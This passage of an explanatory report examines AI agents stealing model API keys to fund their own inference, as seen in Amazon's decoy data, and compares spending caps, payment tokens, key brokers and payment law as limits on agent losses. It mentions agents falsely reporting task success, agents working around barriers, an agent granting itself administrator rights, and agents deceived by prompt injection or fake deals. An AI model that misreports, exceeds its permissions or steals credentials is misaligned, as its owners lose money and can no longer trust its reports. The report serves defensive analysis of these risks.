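Thieves had already found other uses for stolen model access. In 2024 the security firm Permiso deliberately leaked a key to an Amazon cloud account to see who would take it. Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024) reports that someone took it within minutes and used it to run a sexual role-play chat service, which made more than 75,000 successful requests in two days. Such services charge subscribers while the key's owner is billed for the models. eSecurity Planet's *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges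 in Under 10 Minutes* reports that in November 2025 attackers using AI went from exposed credentials to full control of a company's Amazon cloud account in under ten minutes, then used the account's models and graphics processors.

### What Amazon's decoys recorded

On 13 November 2026 CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, published *Amazon Threat Intelligence observes threat actors running cybercrime campaigns with ARTEX AI agents*. Artex is an open-source program that uses AI agents to test an organisation's security. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* explains that the user gives it a target and an objective, one agent plans the work, and others carry it out. A Chinese developer released Artex in late July 2026, and by early October there were reports of attackers using it, according to TechRadar's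 *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers*. The developer has denied responsibility for crimes committed with it.

Amazon runs a worldwide network of decoy servers called MadPot. Between 3 October and 5 November, some of them posed as services that give access to language models. The attackers' agents treated the decoys as their model provider, according to Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026). The agents sent the decoys their instructions, the results of earlier actions, and notes on what they had found, so Amazon could read what the operators had told them to do.

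The main campaign targeted AI applications that their owners had left exposed to the internet. Some of these were gateways, programs that pass a company's requests on to several model providers, so one gateway can hold several providers' keys. The agents extracted the keys, checked that they worked and added them to a shared pool. They graded leads as level 1, keys that had made a working request as level 2, and finds with a measurable payoff, such as readable data or a balance the attackers could spend, as level 3. Keys that had been public for more than 30 days counted as low-value, presumably because most had already been cancelled or used up.

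Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* quotes Amazon calling the campaign "a self-sustaining operation in which stolen keys paid for the LLM inference" behind further thefts. In a separate campaign, attackers used live deepfake video to try to pass identity checks at two cryptocurrency exchanges. The identity-checking company's server rejected the video in every attempt Amazon recorded.

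The agents' records list hundreds of targets, but Amazon says the attackers did not necessarily breach all of them. Amazon also could not verify every outcome in the records, and agents' reports of their own success are unreliable. Some RepliBench models, for example, claimed to have finished tasks they had not started. A level 2 grade is somewhat better evidence than a claim of success because it required a working request, although an agent assigned that grade too.

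Cybernews says Amazon disrupted the campaign on 5 November. Moses' summary gives that date only as the end of the recordings, so the thefts may have continued after that.

Amazon attributes the campaigns with moderate confidence to several separate groups linked to China. It cites instructions in simplified Chinese, computers set to Chinese time, the choice of targets, and tools that such groups commonly use. None of this is conclusive. Some of the Chinese text could have come with Artex, which has a Chinese developer, but the instructions also ruled out targets in mainland China, which is harder to explain by the program's origin. A link to China doesn't necessarily mean that the Chinese government was involved.

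### When stolen keys cover the bill

Whether such an operation can fund its own inference depends on one ratio:

self-funding ratio = usable credit gained ÷ inference cost of finding it

Usable credit is what the thieves can spend before a key stops working. The search can pay for itself if the ratio is above 1, because each dollar spent looking for keys then brings in more than a dollar of new credit. Below 1, somebody has to keep adding money.

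In this example with invented numbers, the agents use $200 worth of inference a day and find ten working keys. The provider's rate limits let the thieves use $20 of credit an hour on each key.

| What the keys' owners do | Credit used per key | Credit from ten keys | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel after ten hours, no spending cap | $200 | $2,000 | 10 |
| Cancel after 30 minutes, no spending cap | $10 | $100 | 0.5 |
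| Cancel after ten hours, $15 cap | $15 | $150 | 0.75 |

To cover the $200, the thieves have to get $20 from each key, which takes an hour. If owners cancel the keys sooner or set a lower cap, the thieves lose money on the search. Doing both wouldn't help the owners further in this case, because the thieves would lose each key after getting $10 from it, before they reached the $15 cap.

However, one key from a careless owner can make up for nine from careful ones. Suppose nine of the keys last 30 minutes and the tenth works without a cap for three weeks. The nine yield $90 in total and the tenth $10,080, for a ratio of about 51. The credit taken with METR's key, worth about $600,000, would have funded this imaginary operation for more than eight years. Better habits among most customers would not be enough to stop the thieves if a few large accounts stayed exposed.

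Attackers can also raise the ratio by using cheaper models. In an alert published the same day as Amazon's report, the FBI said that attackers mostly use Artex with low-cost models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. The FBI attributes this to the models' price, their abilities and their lack of visible safeguards when the user presents the work as security testing. But stolen credit may be for a much more expensive model. If the same work costs $1 on the cheap model and $5 on the expensive one, $100 of stolen credit saves the thieves only $20, so it should count as $20 in the ratio.

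Failed searches lower the ratio, and agents that can't tell when to give up keep using inference on hopeless targets. IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes* reports that in another operation Amazon investigated, agents attacking universities took 148 actions over about 16 hours but failed to gain control of one database.

Amazon does not seem to have published a figure for the numerator or the denominator of the ratio. Its decoys could record the agents' requests, but the bills for the stolen keys went to the providers' customers. "Self-sustaining" therefore describes how the operators organised the work, and the actual ratio could have been above or below 1.

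The campaign ran for at least a month, which suggests that somebody found it worthwhile. The ratio may still not have been above 1, because thieves have other reasons to steal inference. Providers close accounts that they link to attacks, and paying for an account leaves a trail for investigators, as Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* points out. An operator might accept a ratio of 0.8, losing 20 cents per dollar, to stay anonymous.

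### Ten seconds and six hours

Experiments with decoy keys, which look real but open nothing and alert their owner when someone tries them, show more clearly how much time an owner has to react. In September 2026 the security blog ai.rud.is (2026) described a machine in Brussels that took a decoy key and tried it ten seconds later, with a single request to the smallest and cheapest model in Amazon's Nova family. The request failed. The same thing had happened on another day from another continent, also with a ten-second gap.

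The author attributes this to a bot. A program can take a key and make one fixed request without a language model, so the experiment is weak evidence about agents. The author suggests that the request may have checked whether the key worked before someone listed it for sale, though the thief could also have wanted to use a model cheaply or to find out what else the key gave access to.

In the invented example, a thief using $20 an hour would have spent less than six cents after ten seconds, which is too soon for any human owner to have cancelled the key. The ratio depends on how long the key keeps working after that, and the attackers' haste can help the owner. *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports that Tracebit ran Artex 59 times in an Amazon cloud environment containing decoys. Artex touched at least one decoy in every run, usually within five minutes. Tracebit sells decoys,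 and real attackers may be more careful, but an alert after five minutes would leave the owner plenty of time to cancel the key before the one-hour break-even point.

Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports Google's account of a much larger theft. An attacker who apparently wanted money used an AI coding chatbot and a team of agents to plan, build and carry out a mass credential-harvesting campaign in less than six hours. The campaign compromised thousands of third-party credentials. The attacker had already broken into an organisation's cloud account and ran the agents from there, so their traffic came from a legitimate company's addresses.

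Google says the system scanned for weaknesses, collected credentials and fixed technical problems without manual work at any stage. This is strong evidence that agents can quickly do the work of large-scale theft, but it does not show that they funded themselves, because Google does not say that the stolen credentials paid for the agents.

Attempts to attack AI software have also increased. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) reports that Amazon's decoys recorded about 680,000 attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third. Attempts on other technologies rose by about 80% over the same period. The median time before a new decoy attracted an attack on AI software fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. These attempts were all against decoys, and a few attackers could account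 for many of them. If the number of thieves is growing too, the ratio for each thief should eventually fall, because several will find the same key and share its remaining credit.

### The market in stolen model access

A thief who finds more credit than the agents need can sell the rest. Google says that the underground market for AI accounts gained buyers and sellers in 2026, and that the average advertised price per account more than doubled.

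Advertised prices are an imperfect guide because sellers may get less than they ask. The average could also have risen because sellers had better accounts to offer. But if buyers really are paying twice as much, demand has grown faster than supply, and stealing keys has become more profitable even for thieves who never run a model.

Google also found an exposed server that held more than 23,800 secrets, including keys to cloud and AI services, and a system for checking and managing them. Some of the secrets have nothing to do with AI and an unknown share may no longer work, so multiplying their number by a typical account price would not give a reliable estimate of their value.

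Some attackers use other people's model servers directly instead of stealing keys. The security company Zenity set up its own decoys, and its *Proof Over Prediction* reports that attackers ran agents on exposed AI systems and aimed them at third parties without the owners' knowledge. This may explain why the Artex agents sent their requests to Amazon's decoys, which looked like free model access.

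### Who was in charge

*Pirater pour survivre* ("hacking to survive"; Baba Aissa, 2026) describes how the attackers used the stolen keys to run their own agents. The title fits the economics, since agents stop running without inference. But it makes the campaign sound like the "earn or die" experiment, in which the model had information that its running time depended on its income. The Artex agents looked for keys because their operators told them to, unlike the agents that took keys without being asked.

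According to Cybernews, the operators gave the agents a fixed order of countries to work through and told them to put companies' live websites ahead of personal projects. They also ruled out government sites and mainland China, set rules for grading keys, and required the agents to hide where their traffic came from. Within those limits, the agents dealt with each target themselves. This resembles level 3, the most autonomous level on Mao and colleagues' scale.

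In the universities case, the operator and the agents divided the work in a similar way. The operator supplied lists of addresses and one objective, and the agents took about 11 minutes to find and exploit a previously unknown flaw in a medical imaging program. After they got into one network, the operator directed them to more machines.

In December, Amazon described an agent that seemed to need even less direction. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) reports that the agent found fake cloud credentials on a decoy server, tested them within ten seconds, and carried out 94 actions in under 13 minutes. One was a request for a key to Bedrock, the Amazon service that sells access to language models. Amazon judged with moderate confidence that the agent was autonomous, meaning that no person was choosing its steps. A decoy can't show who launched the agent or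 who would have received the key.

In the Artex campaign, the proceeds went back into the operators' own supply of inference, though the operators could presumably have sold the surplus or switched the agents off. A key to a language model also doesn't cover the server that Artex has to run on, and the researchers quoted by TechRadar found attackers renting space at Alibaba Cloud for a modified version of it. So even with a ratio well above 1, the operation would have funded only its inference, and someone else would have had to pay for the hosting and the operators' time.

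Attackers can steal hosting too. In Google's case, the attacker ran the agents in a victim's cloud account. An operation that stole both its servers and its inference would have few running costs, though it would still take up its operators' time.

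## Which limits on spending and access reduce the damage?

Spending caps and quick cancellation limit what a thief can do with a stolen key and what an agent can lose through its own mistakes. They work best when software outside the model enforces them. A card with a $100 limit declines any payment that would exceed it, but a model may not follow an instruction to spend at most $100, just as Cass handed over its passwords despite the warning about George.

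### How a purchase with ChatGPT Wallet works

On 13 November 2026 OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its "dots" (agents that run continuously inside ChatGPT) pay in online shops. OpenAI built it with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. According to The Paypers and Business Today, a purchase goes like this:

1. The user adds a card once, through a secure form. The bank may ask for a one-time check.
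2. The user asks the dot to buy something. The dot finds the product and prepares the checkout.
3. The user sees the items, the total and the chosen card, and approves the purchase with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan.
4. The wallet records what the user authorised.
5. The card network issues a payment token with its own number, security code and expiry date. The dot pays with the token at the shop's ordinary checkout, and the charge goes to the real card.

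Neither the dot nor the shop sees the real card number, so neither can leak it. The user also approves the purchase with a fingerprint, outside the model, so a dishonest seller's text might persuade the dot to choose the wrong shoes but can't approve the payment.

The protection the token adds depends on its restrictions. Card networks can limit a token to one shop or one amount. With both limits in place, any charge by the shop above the amount the user approved would be declined. Business Today describes the wallet's tokens as single-use, which would make a leaked token useless after the purchase.

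Press reports disagree about whether ChatGPT Wallet users can already set spending limits. Business Today says they can, but the steps it lists have the user approve every purchase. OpenAI describes limits as a later step. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) quotes a statement in which the company expects users to delegate whole purchases "over time", within limits on the amount, the type of goods or the period. The launch post quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet That Allows AI Agents To Pay For You* (2026) also says that every purchase requires a security check. OpenAI's account is the more reliable one because the company knows its own product best, and on that account the wallet gives an agent little freedom to spend for now. On Mao and colleagues' scale, it is closer to level 0, where the agent only advises, than to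 level 1.

A year earlier, in September 2025, OpenAI had launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy things directly in ChatGPT (Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT, in a radical shift* (2025)). OpenAI later abandoned it. The new wallet instead works with the checkout pages that shops already have.

### What other payment designs enforce

Mastercard's Agent Pay also replaces the card number with a token. It checks that the buyer has authorised the agent, and it lets both the shop and the bank that issued the card know that an agent is paying, The Paypers reports. A companion product called Verifiable Intent records what the buyer wanted, so a bank could compare this with the basket in a dispute. But the record can miss a mistake if the buyer's request left something out. In Visa's television test, the customer's first message didn't mention the family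 videos, so a record of it would not have shown that the agent had bought the wrong television.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses the signed mandates described earlier. A customer who is present at the purchase signs the final basket. One who wants the agent to buy later, for instance when concert tickets go on sale, signs conditions in advance, such as a maximum price and a deadline. Software can check a price limit exactly, but not a condition like "good seats".

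A one-time virtual card is a simpler design. A bank or payment company issues a card number for a single purchase, often with a maximum amount, and the agent can use it at any shop that takes cards. A forgotten subscription can't renew because the number no longer works. According to The Paypers, Mastercard does not support these cards as a solution for agents and calls them a bridge towards full use of tokens. One argument for Mastercard's position is that an ordinary virtual card number doesn't tell the shop or the bank that an agent is paying. However, Mastercard also sees an opportunity to charge for new uses of its tokens. A virtual card with a $100 limit is enough for an owner who only wants to lose no more than $100.

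Agents can pay for data without an account through the x402 protocol, which mostly uses stablecoins. These are crypto tokens whose issuers try to keep them at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The agent's wallet signs each payment, and changing the amount or recipient afterwards invalidates the signature. The protocol sets no monthly limit, so an agent can spend up to the wallet's balance or any lower cap set by the software that holds the key. No card company can reverse a mistaken payment, which hardly matters when an agent pays a cent for a weather report but would matter a lot for a $900 laptop.

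Walmart enforces limits on agents in its own shop. In October 2026 it announced Agent Profiles, which give each agent a separate profile within the customer's account. The customer can require approval for every purchase or let the agent buy alone up to a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. Agents don't get access to the payment card data, and the customer can revoke an agent's access at any time, according to CNA's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. An agent with such a profile can waste money only at Walmart, and the customer can usually return the goods.

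It is unclear whether Walmart's limit applies to each order, each month or the whole life of the profile. Digiday's *Walmart is letting Meta’s Muse shop its shelves* says the agent can "spend up to that amount without seeking approval each time", which sounds more like a running total. Walmart compares a profile to an authorised user on a credit card, which might suggest a limit that renews every month. With a $200 limit, ten orders could cost $2,000 if the limit applies to each order, but no more than $200 if it is a running total.

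### How much an agent can lose under a cap

The largest possible loss from purchases is the smallest of these three amounts:

- the money the agent can reach;
- the total cap, if there is one;
- the cap per purchase × the number of purchases before somebody stops the agent.

Suppose an agent goes wrong at its owner's bedtime and tries to make a $100 purchase every ten minutes. By the time the owner wakes up a little over eight hours later, the agent has tried to make 50 purchases.

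| Limit | Most it can spend overnight |
|---|---|
| $100 per purchase, no total | $5,000 |
| $100 per purchase, $500 per calendar day | $1,000, because the cap resets at midnight |
| Prepaid balance of $200, no automatic reload | $200 |
| Prepaid balance of $200 with automatic reload | $5,000, if every purchase goes through |

A cap per purchase does little here because it doesn't limit the number of purchases. An agent that can't place a $180 order might place two $90 orders instead. It wouldn't need bad intentions to do this. Several agents in OpenAI's incident reports tried to get past barriers so they could finish the job.

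The most an agent can spend is the sum of its caps across all accounts and over time. Stripe, for example, sets a separate limit for each provider. Even with one provider, a $100 monthly cap allows $600 in spending if nobody checks the bill for six months.

A cap can also be too low. The agents that Dentsu tested placed orders of about $84 on average, so a $50 limit would have blocked many of the purchases Dentsu wanted, and a prepaid $200 would have run out after two or three. An owner who has to raise the limit every few days may eventually set it far too high.

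A limit on purchases would not have helped with Cass's paper clips, because the money went to inference. An agent therefore also needs a cap on model tokens or on the number of steps it can take before it has to ask whether the task is still worth the cost.

### Limiting what a key can do

Narrow permissions limit the damage a key can do, much as a low balance limits how much money can be lost. Furze's agent needed to upload drafts to a website and gave itself a password with full administrator rights. A credential that could only create drafts would have been enough. Someone who stole it could have filled the site with unwanted drafts but could not have taken over the site.

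Narrow permissions can leave more room for theft than they appear to. Cryptocurrency exchanges commonly let customers create a key that can trade but can't withdraw funds. A thief with such a key can still take money by making the account buy an obscure coin that the thief is selling at an inflated price.

A short lifetime also limits the damage, because a stolen key soon stops working. The thief who used METR's key took credit worth roughly $1,200 an hour, and the suspected thief in the Gemini case ran up about $1,700 an hour. At those rates, each stolen key would have cost its owner at most about $1,200 or $1,700 if it had expired after an hour. But METR's attacker could give orders to the agents and had added a login to the server, so the attacker could probably have asked for a new key when the old one expired. Short lifetimes help most when a key has leaked but the thief has no other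 access to the system.

A daily cap would have limited the loss even with the attacker still on the server, provided that the attacker could not change it. At $500 a day, three weeks of theft would have used $10,500 of credit instead of about $600,000. But METR's researchers use so many model tokens that a single $500 cap would have stopped their work too. Giving each agent or experiment its own key, with a cap sized to its needs, avoids some of that problem and also shows which agent's key has leaked.

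### A broker that keeps the key

An owner can also keep the key away from the agent altogether. A key broker is a program that stands between the agent and an online service:

1. The agent sends the broker a request without a key, for example to upload a draft.
2. The broker checks whether its rules allow this agent to do that, and how much the agent has already spent.
3. If the request is within the rules, the broker adds the key and sends the request to the service.
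4. The broker passes the service's answer back to the agent, without the key.

An agent that never receives a key can't publish it, as Cass did, or send it to its model provider in every later request. The broker can also track spending and enforce a cap on a key whose provider doesn't offer one. This would have helped METR, whose key could not be capped at the time.

Anyone who controls the agent can still use the key through the broker. If George had persuaded an agent with a broker to upload something foolish, the broker would have checked the rules and uploaded it. A broker also holds many keys in one place, which makes it an attractive target, like the gateways that the Artex agents attacked.

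Meta describes a similar arrangement for Muse, its shopping agent. According to the company's announcement, quoted by Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, passwords and payment details go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. Amazon objects that Muse appears to capture and store Amazon customers' credentials. Both could be right, since Meta may keep a password on its servers that the model never sees. Users of such a service no longer have to trust the model to keep their passwords secret, but they do have to trust the company.

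### Alerts and cancellation

An alert is weaker than a cap because somebody has to act on it. If the overnight shopper's owner sees a message at the first purchase and cancels the card half an hour later, the loss is $300 or $400, but if the owner misses the message, the loss is the full $5,000. Billing alerts for cloud services can also lag behind the spending. At the Gemini thief's rate, an alert eight hours late would arrive after almost $14,000 of charges.

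Decoy keys give earlier warning because nobody has a legitimate reason to use one. A warning as early as those in Tracebit's tests would prevent most of the loss if a program cancelled the real keys automatically, or if someone were awake to cancel them.

Cancelling one key may not end the intrusion. METR's attacker and the agents in the Hugging Face incident had both created other ways back in. The owner also needs to find and cancel any credentials the agent or thief created, which is easier with a record of everything the agent has opened.

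### Which limit works against which loss

The limits do not work equally well against the four causes of loss described earlier.

| Limit | Someone deceives the agent | The agent is careless | A stranger can give the agent orders | A thief breaks into an account or server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each purchase | Works if the owner notices | Works if the owner notices | Works if approval needs the owner's own device | Works if approval needs the owner's own device |
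| Total cap or prepaid balance | Limits the loss | Limits the loss, but not inference cost | Limits the loss unless the stranger can raise the cap | Limits the loss unless the thief can raise the cap |
| One-time payment token | Prevents repeat charges | Makes a leaked number useless after one payment | Little help if the agent can request more | Makes a stolen number useless after one payment |
| Signed mandate | Little help before the signature | Little help before the signature | Reveals later changes to the basket | Reveals later changes, unless the thief has the signing key |
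| Narrow permissions | Limit what the agent can do | Limit what the agent can do | Limit what the stranger can do | Limit what a stolen key can do |
| Short-lived key | Limits how long a revealed key works | Limits how long a leaked key works | Little help until someone closes the hole | Helps if the thief can't get the next key |
| Key broker | Keeps the key secret, but the agent can misuse it | Keeps the agent from publishing the key | Keeps the key secret, but the stranger can use it | Little help if the thief breaks into the broker |
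| Alert and cancellation | Helps if somebody notices the deception | Shortens the loss | Shortens the loss | Shortens the loss |

Spending caps and narrow permissions depend on the fewest conditions, because they work even if nobody notices that something has gone wrong. Human approval and alerts can catch problems that no fixed rule anticipates, but only while someone is paying attention.

### Where the limits fail

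A valid signature doesn't make a purchase sensible, as the basketball shoe test showed, and a spending cap limits the price of a bad choice but doesn't improve the choice. Search Engine Journal's *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* describes a test in which nine AI models shopped from lists containing an obvious fake deal, with a perfect rating and a price at least three quarters below normal. The models bought it 65% of the time when it came first in the list and 34% of the time when it came elsewhere. Because the fake was cheaper than the honest products, a spending cap would have been less likely to block it.

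Requiring the owner's approval can catch such purchases if the owner looks at the approval screen and the screen shows the problem. ChatGPT Wallet shows the items, the total and the card, so a user would probably notice that a television costs too much, but might not notice that it can't play the video format they need, because the name and price don't reveal that.

The owner's attention matters as much. In Visa's test, about 23 of every 100 runs ended in an unjustified purchase. Using hypothetical catch rates, an owner who caught 80% of these would let about five through, while one who had got used to tapping "approve" and caught only 20% would let about 18 through. OpenAI does not seem to have published the share of wrong purchases that its approval step catches, and the wallet has not been out for long. A good test would mix wrong items in with ordinary requests and check whether people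 still noticed them after their fiftieth approval.

The closest measurement in the wallet reports is a survey of stated preferences by the identity company Okta, cited in Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026). In it, 67% of consumers said they were unlikely to let an agent complete a purchase without review, but 62% of early adopters of the technology said they would. If their behaviour matches their answers, the people most likely to use shopping agents are less likely than other consumers to check what the agents buy.

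The live fish at the *Wall Street Journal* probably got past a human approver too, but one newsroom is not much of a sample.

The basic case for spending caps doesn't depend on experiments, because a prepaid $200 card can't pay for $5,000 worth of goods. It remains uncertain whether people choose sensible caps and leave them alone, and whether agents find ways around them. The strongest measured effect of safeguards described here was the drop in break-ins when OpenAI added the instructions and software used in its products, but that result concerned hacking, not shopping.

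Spending caps also don't prevent data leaks. An agent with a $20 limit can still reveal its owner's address, medical purchases or the recovery phrase of a wallet that holds $50,000. Giving the agent access to less data limits this kind of loss. Walmart's connection to Muse is meant to do this. According to Digiday, Walmart can tell the agent which milk a customer usually buys without sharing the customer's whole shopping history.

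### Shops that turn agents away

Shops and banks can stop an agent's purchase even when its owner has approved it. OpenAI warns that fraud systems may decline or cancel legitimate purchases made with its wallet, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026). OpenAI asks shops to recognise Web Bot Auth, in which an agent signs its requests so that websites can verify where they come from, and is working with fraud-prevention companies so that they recognise these purchases.

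This should reduce false alarms, but an agent that a dishonest seller has deceived also sends correctly signed requests and pays with a valid token. If a fraud system becomes more lenient towards every signed agent, it may miss a strange order that it would previously have flagged.

An agent that identifies itself is also easier to block. Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September 2026. Constantin reports that Meta had refused Amazon's request to remove Amazon's shop from Muse. Amazon complained about the stored credentials and said that the agent didn't identify itself while browsing. It also said that agents bypass the personalized recommendations on its pages.

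Amazon also has commercial reasons to block outside agents. It promotes its own shopping agents, and its advertising business, which brought in $20 billion in the third quarter of 2026, could suffer if fewer shoppers see paid placements, according to Digiday. Blocking outside agents prevents good purchases at Amazon as well as bad ones. Other companies are also restricting AI agents. In November, United Airlines announced limits on their access to its site and app, including access through travel agencies, Steele reports.

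It is still disputed whether US law helps a shop keep agents out. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, which makes Comet, a browser with a built-in AI assistant. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts, but an appeals court suspended the order during the appeal and cancelled it on 4 August.

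The appeals court's reasoning depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's machine. The assistant sends screenshots of the browser window to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon's servers. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote that the assistant is a tool, not a person, and that the user is the one who accesses Amazon with its help. He added that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for helping Perplexity.

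Smith limited the decision to the facts before the court and left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, which its notice to Muse users relies on. So the ruling doesn't require Amazon to let agents in.

Amazon asked the appeals court to intervene again, and the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Later that month, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. On 1 December, a federal judge in California threw out part of the complaint but allowed Amazon to try to prove its claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads, according to Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026).

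### Who pays for a mistaken purchase

Smith notes in the opinion that there is "little to no existing caselaw" on how to assign responsibility for what agents do. Payment law was written for cases in which people use their cards themselves or have them stolen, and an agent's mistake fits neither well.

In the United States, the Truth in Lending Act limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. Use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from the purchase. An owner who gives an agent a card and asks it to buy running shoes will have trouble arguing that it had no authority to buy the wrong pair. The owner can dispute a charge if the shoes never arrive or aren't what the shop agreed to deliver. If the shop sends exactly what the agent ordered, the owner has to rely on the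 shop's returns policy.

Debit cards fall under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which gives weaker protection. A customer's liability starts at $50 but can rise to $500 or more if they report a loss late. The Act also doesn't protect customers against payments made by someone they gave the card or password to, until they tell the bank that this person no longer has permission. If a court treated an agent as such a person, the customer would bear the loss. The customer would probably also bear it if the court treated the agent as a tool, as Smith did under the hacking law, because the payment would then count as the customer's own.

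Someone whose card number is stolen is in a much better position, because the thief had no authority to use it. Prompt injection is a harder case because the owner authorised the agent to pay, but an outsider caused the particular payment. A bank could compare it to scams in which customers send the money themselves, for which US law often makes them bear the loss. The owner could reply that the outsider had in effect taken over the card.

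The EU's second Payment Services Directive requires banks to refund payments the customer did not consent to. If a card is lost or stolen, the customer bears at most €50 of the loss, except in cases of fraud or gross negligence. Many online payments also require two different kinds of proof of the customer's identity, such as a fingerprint and a registered phone. For remote payments, this check must be tied to the specific amount and recipient.

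Approval of each purchase, as in ChatGPT Wallet, fits that rule well, although the wallet is not yet available in Europe. When an agent shops alone, its owner gives permission before the shop and the amount are known, so that permission fits the rule less well. Approving each purchase would also make it harder for customers to dispute a mistake as unauthorised, because the record would show that they had approved the items and the price.

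European buyers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, no matter who made the mistake. They can return an unwanted television that an agent bought, though they may have to pay for the return. The exceptions include fresh food, goods made to order, and hotel rooms or concert tickets for a particular date. US federal law has no general equivalent for online shopping.

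Companies that sell agents could take on some of this risk. Myle notes in *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet for AI Agent Payments* that the launch materials did not fully explain how refunds, returns or agent errors would work. OpenAI says that users keep their card's usual protection in eligible disputes, such as those over defective goods, but that example doesn't cover an agent buying a working television of the wrong kind.

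Card protections don't cover every way an agent can spend. A stablecoin payment has no card issuer to handle disputes. Liability for charges made with a stolen API key depends largely on the provider's contract.
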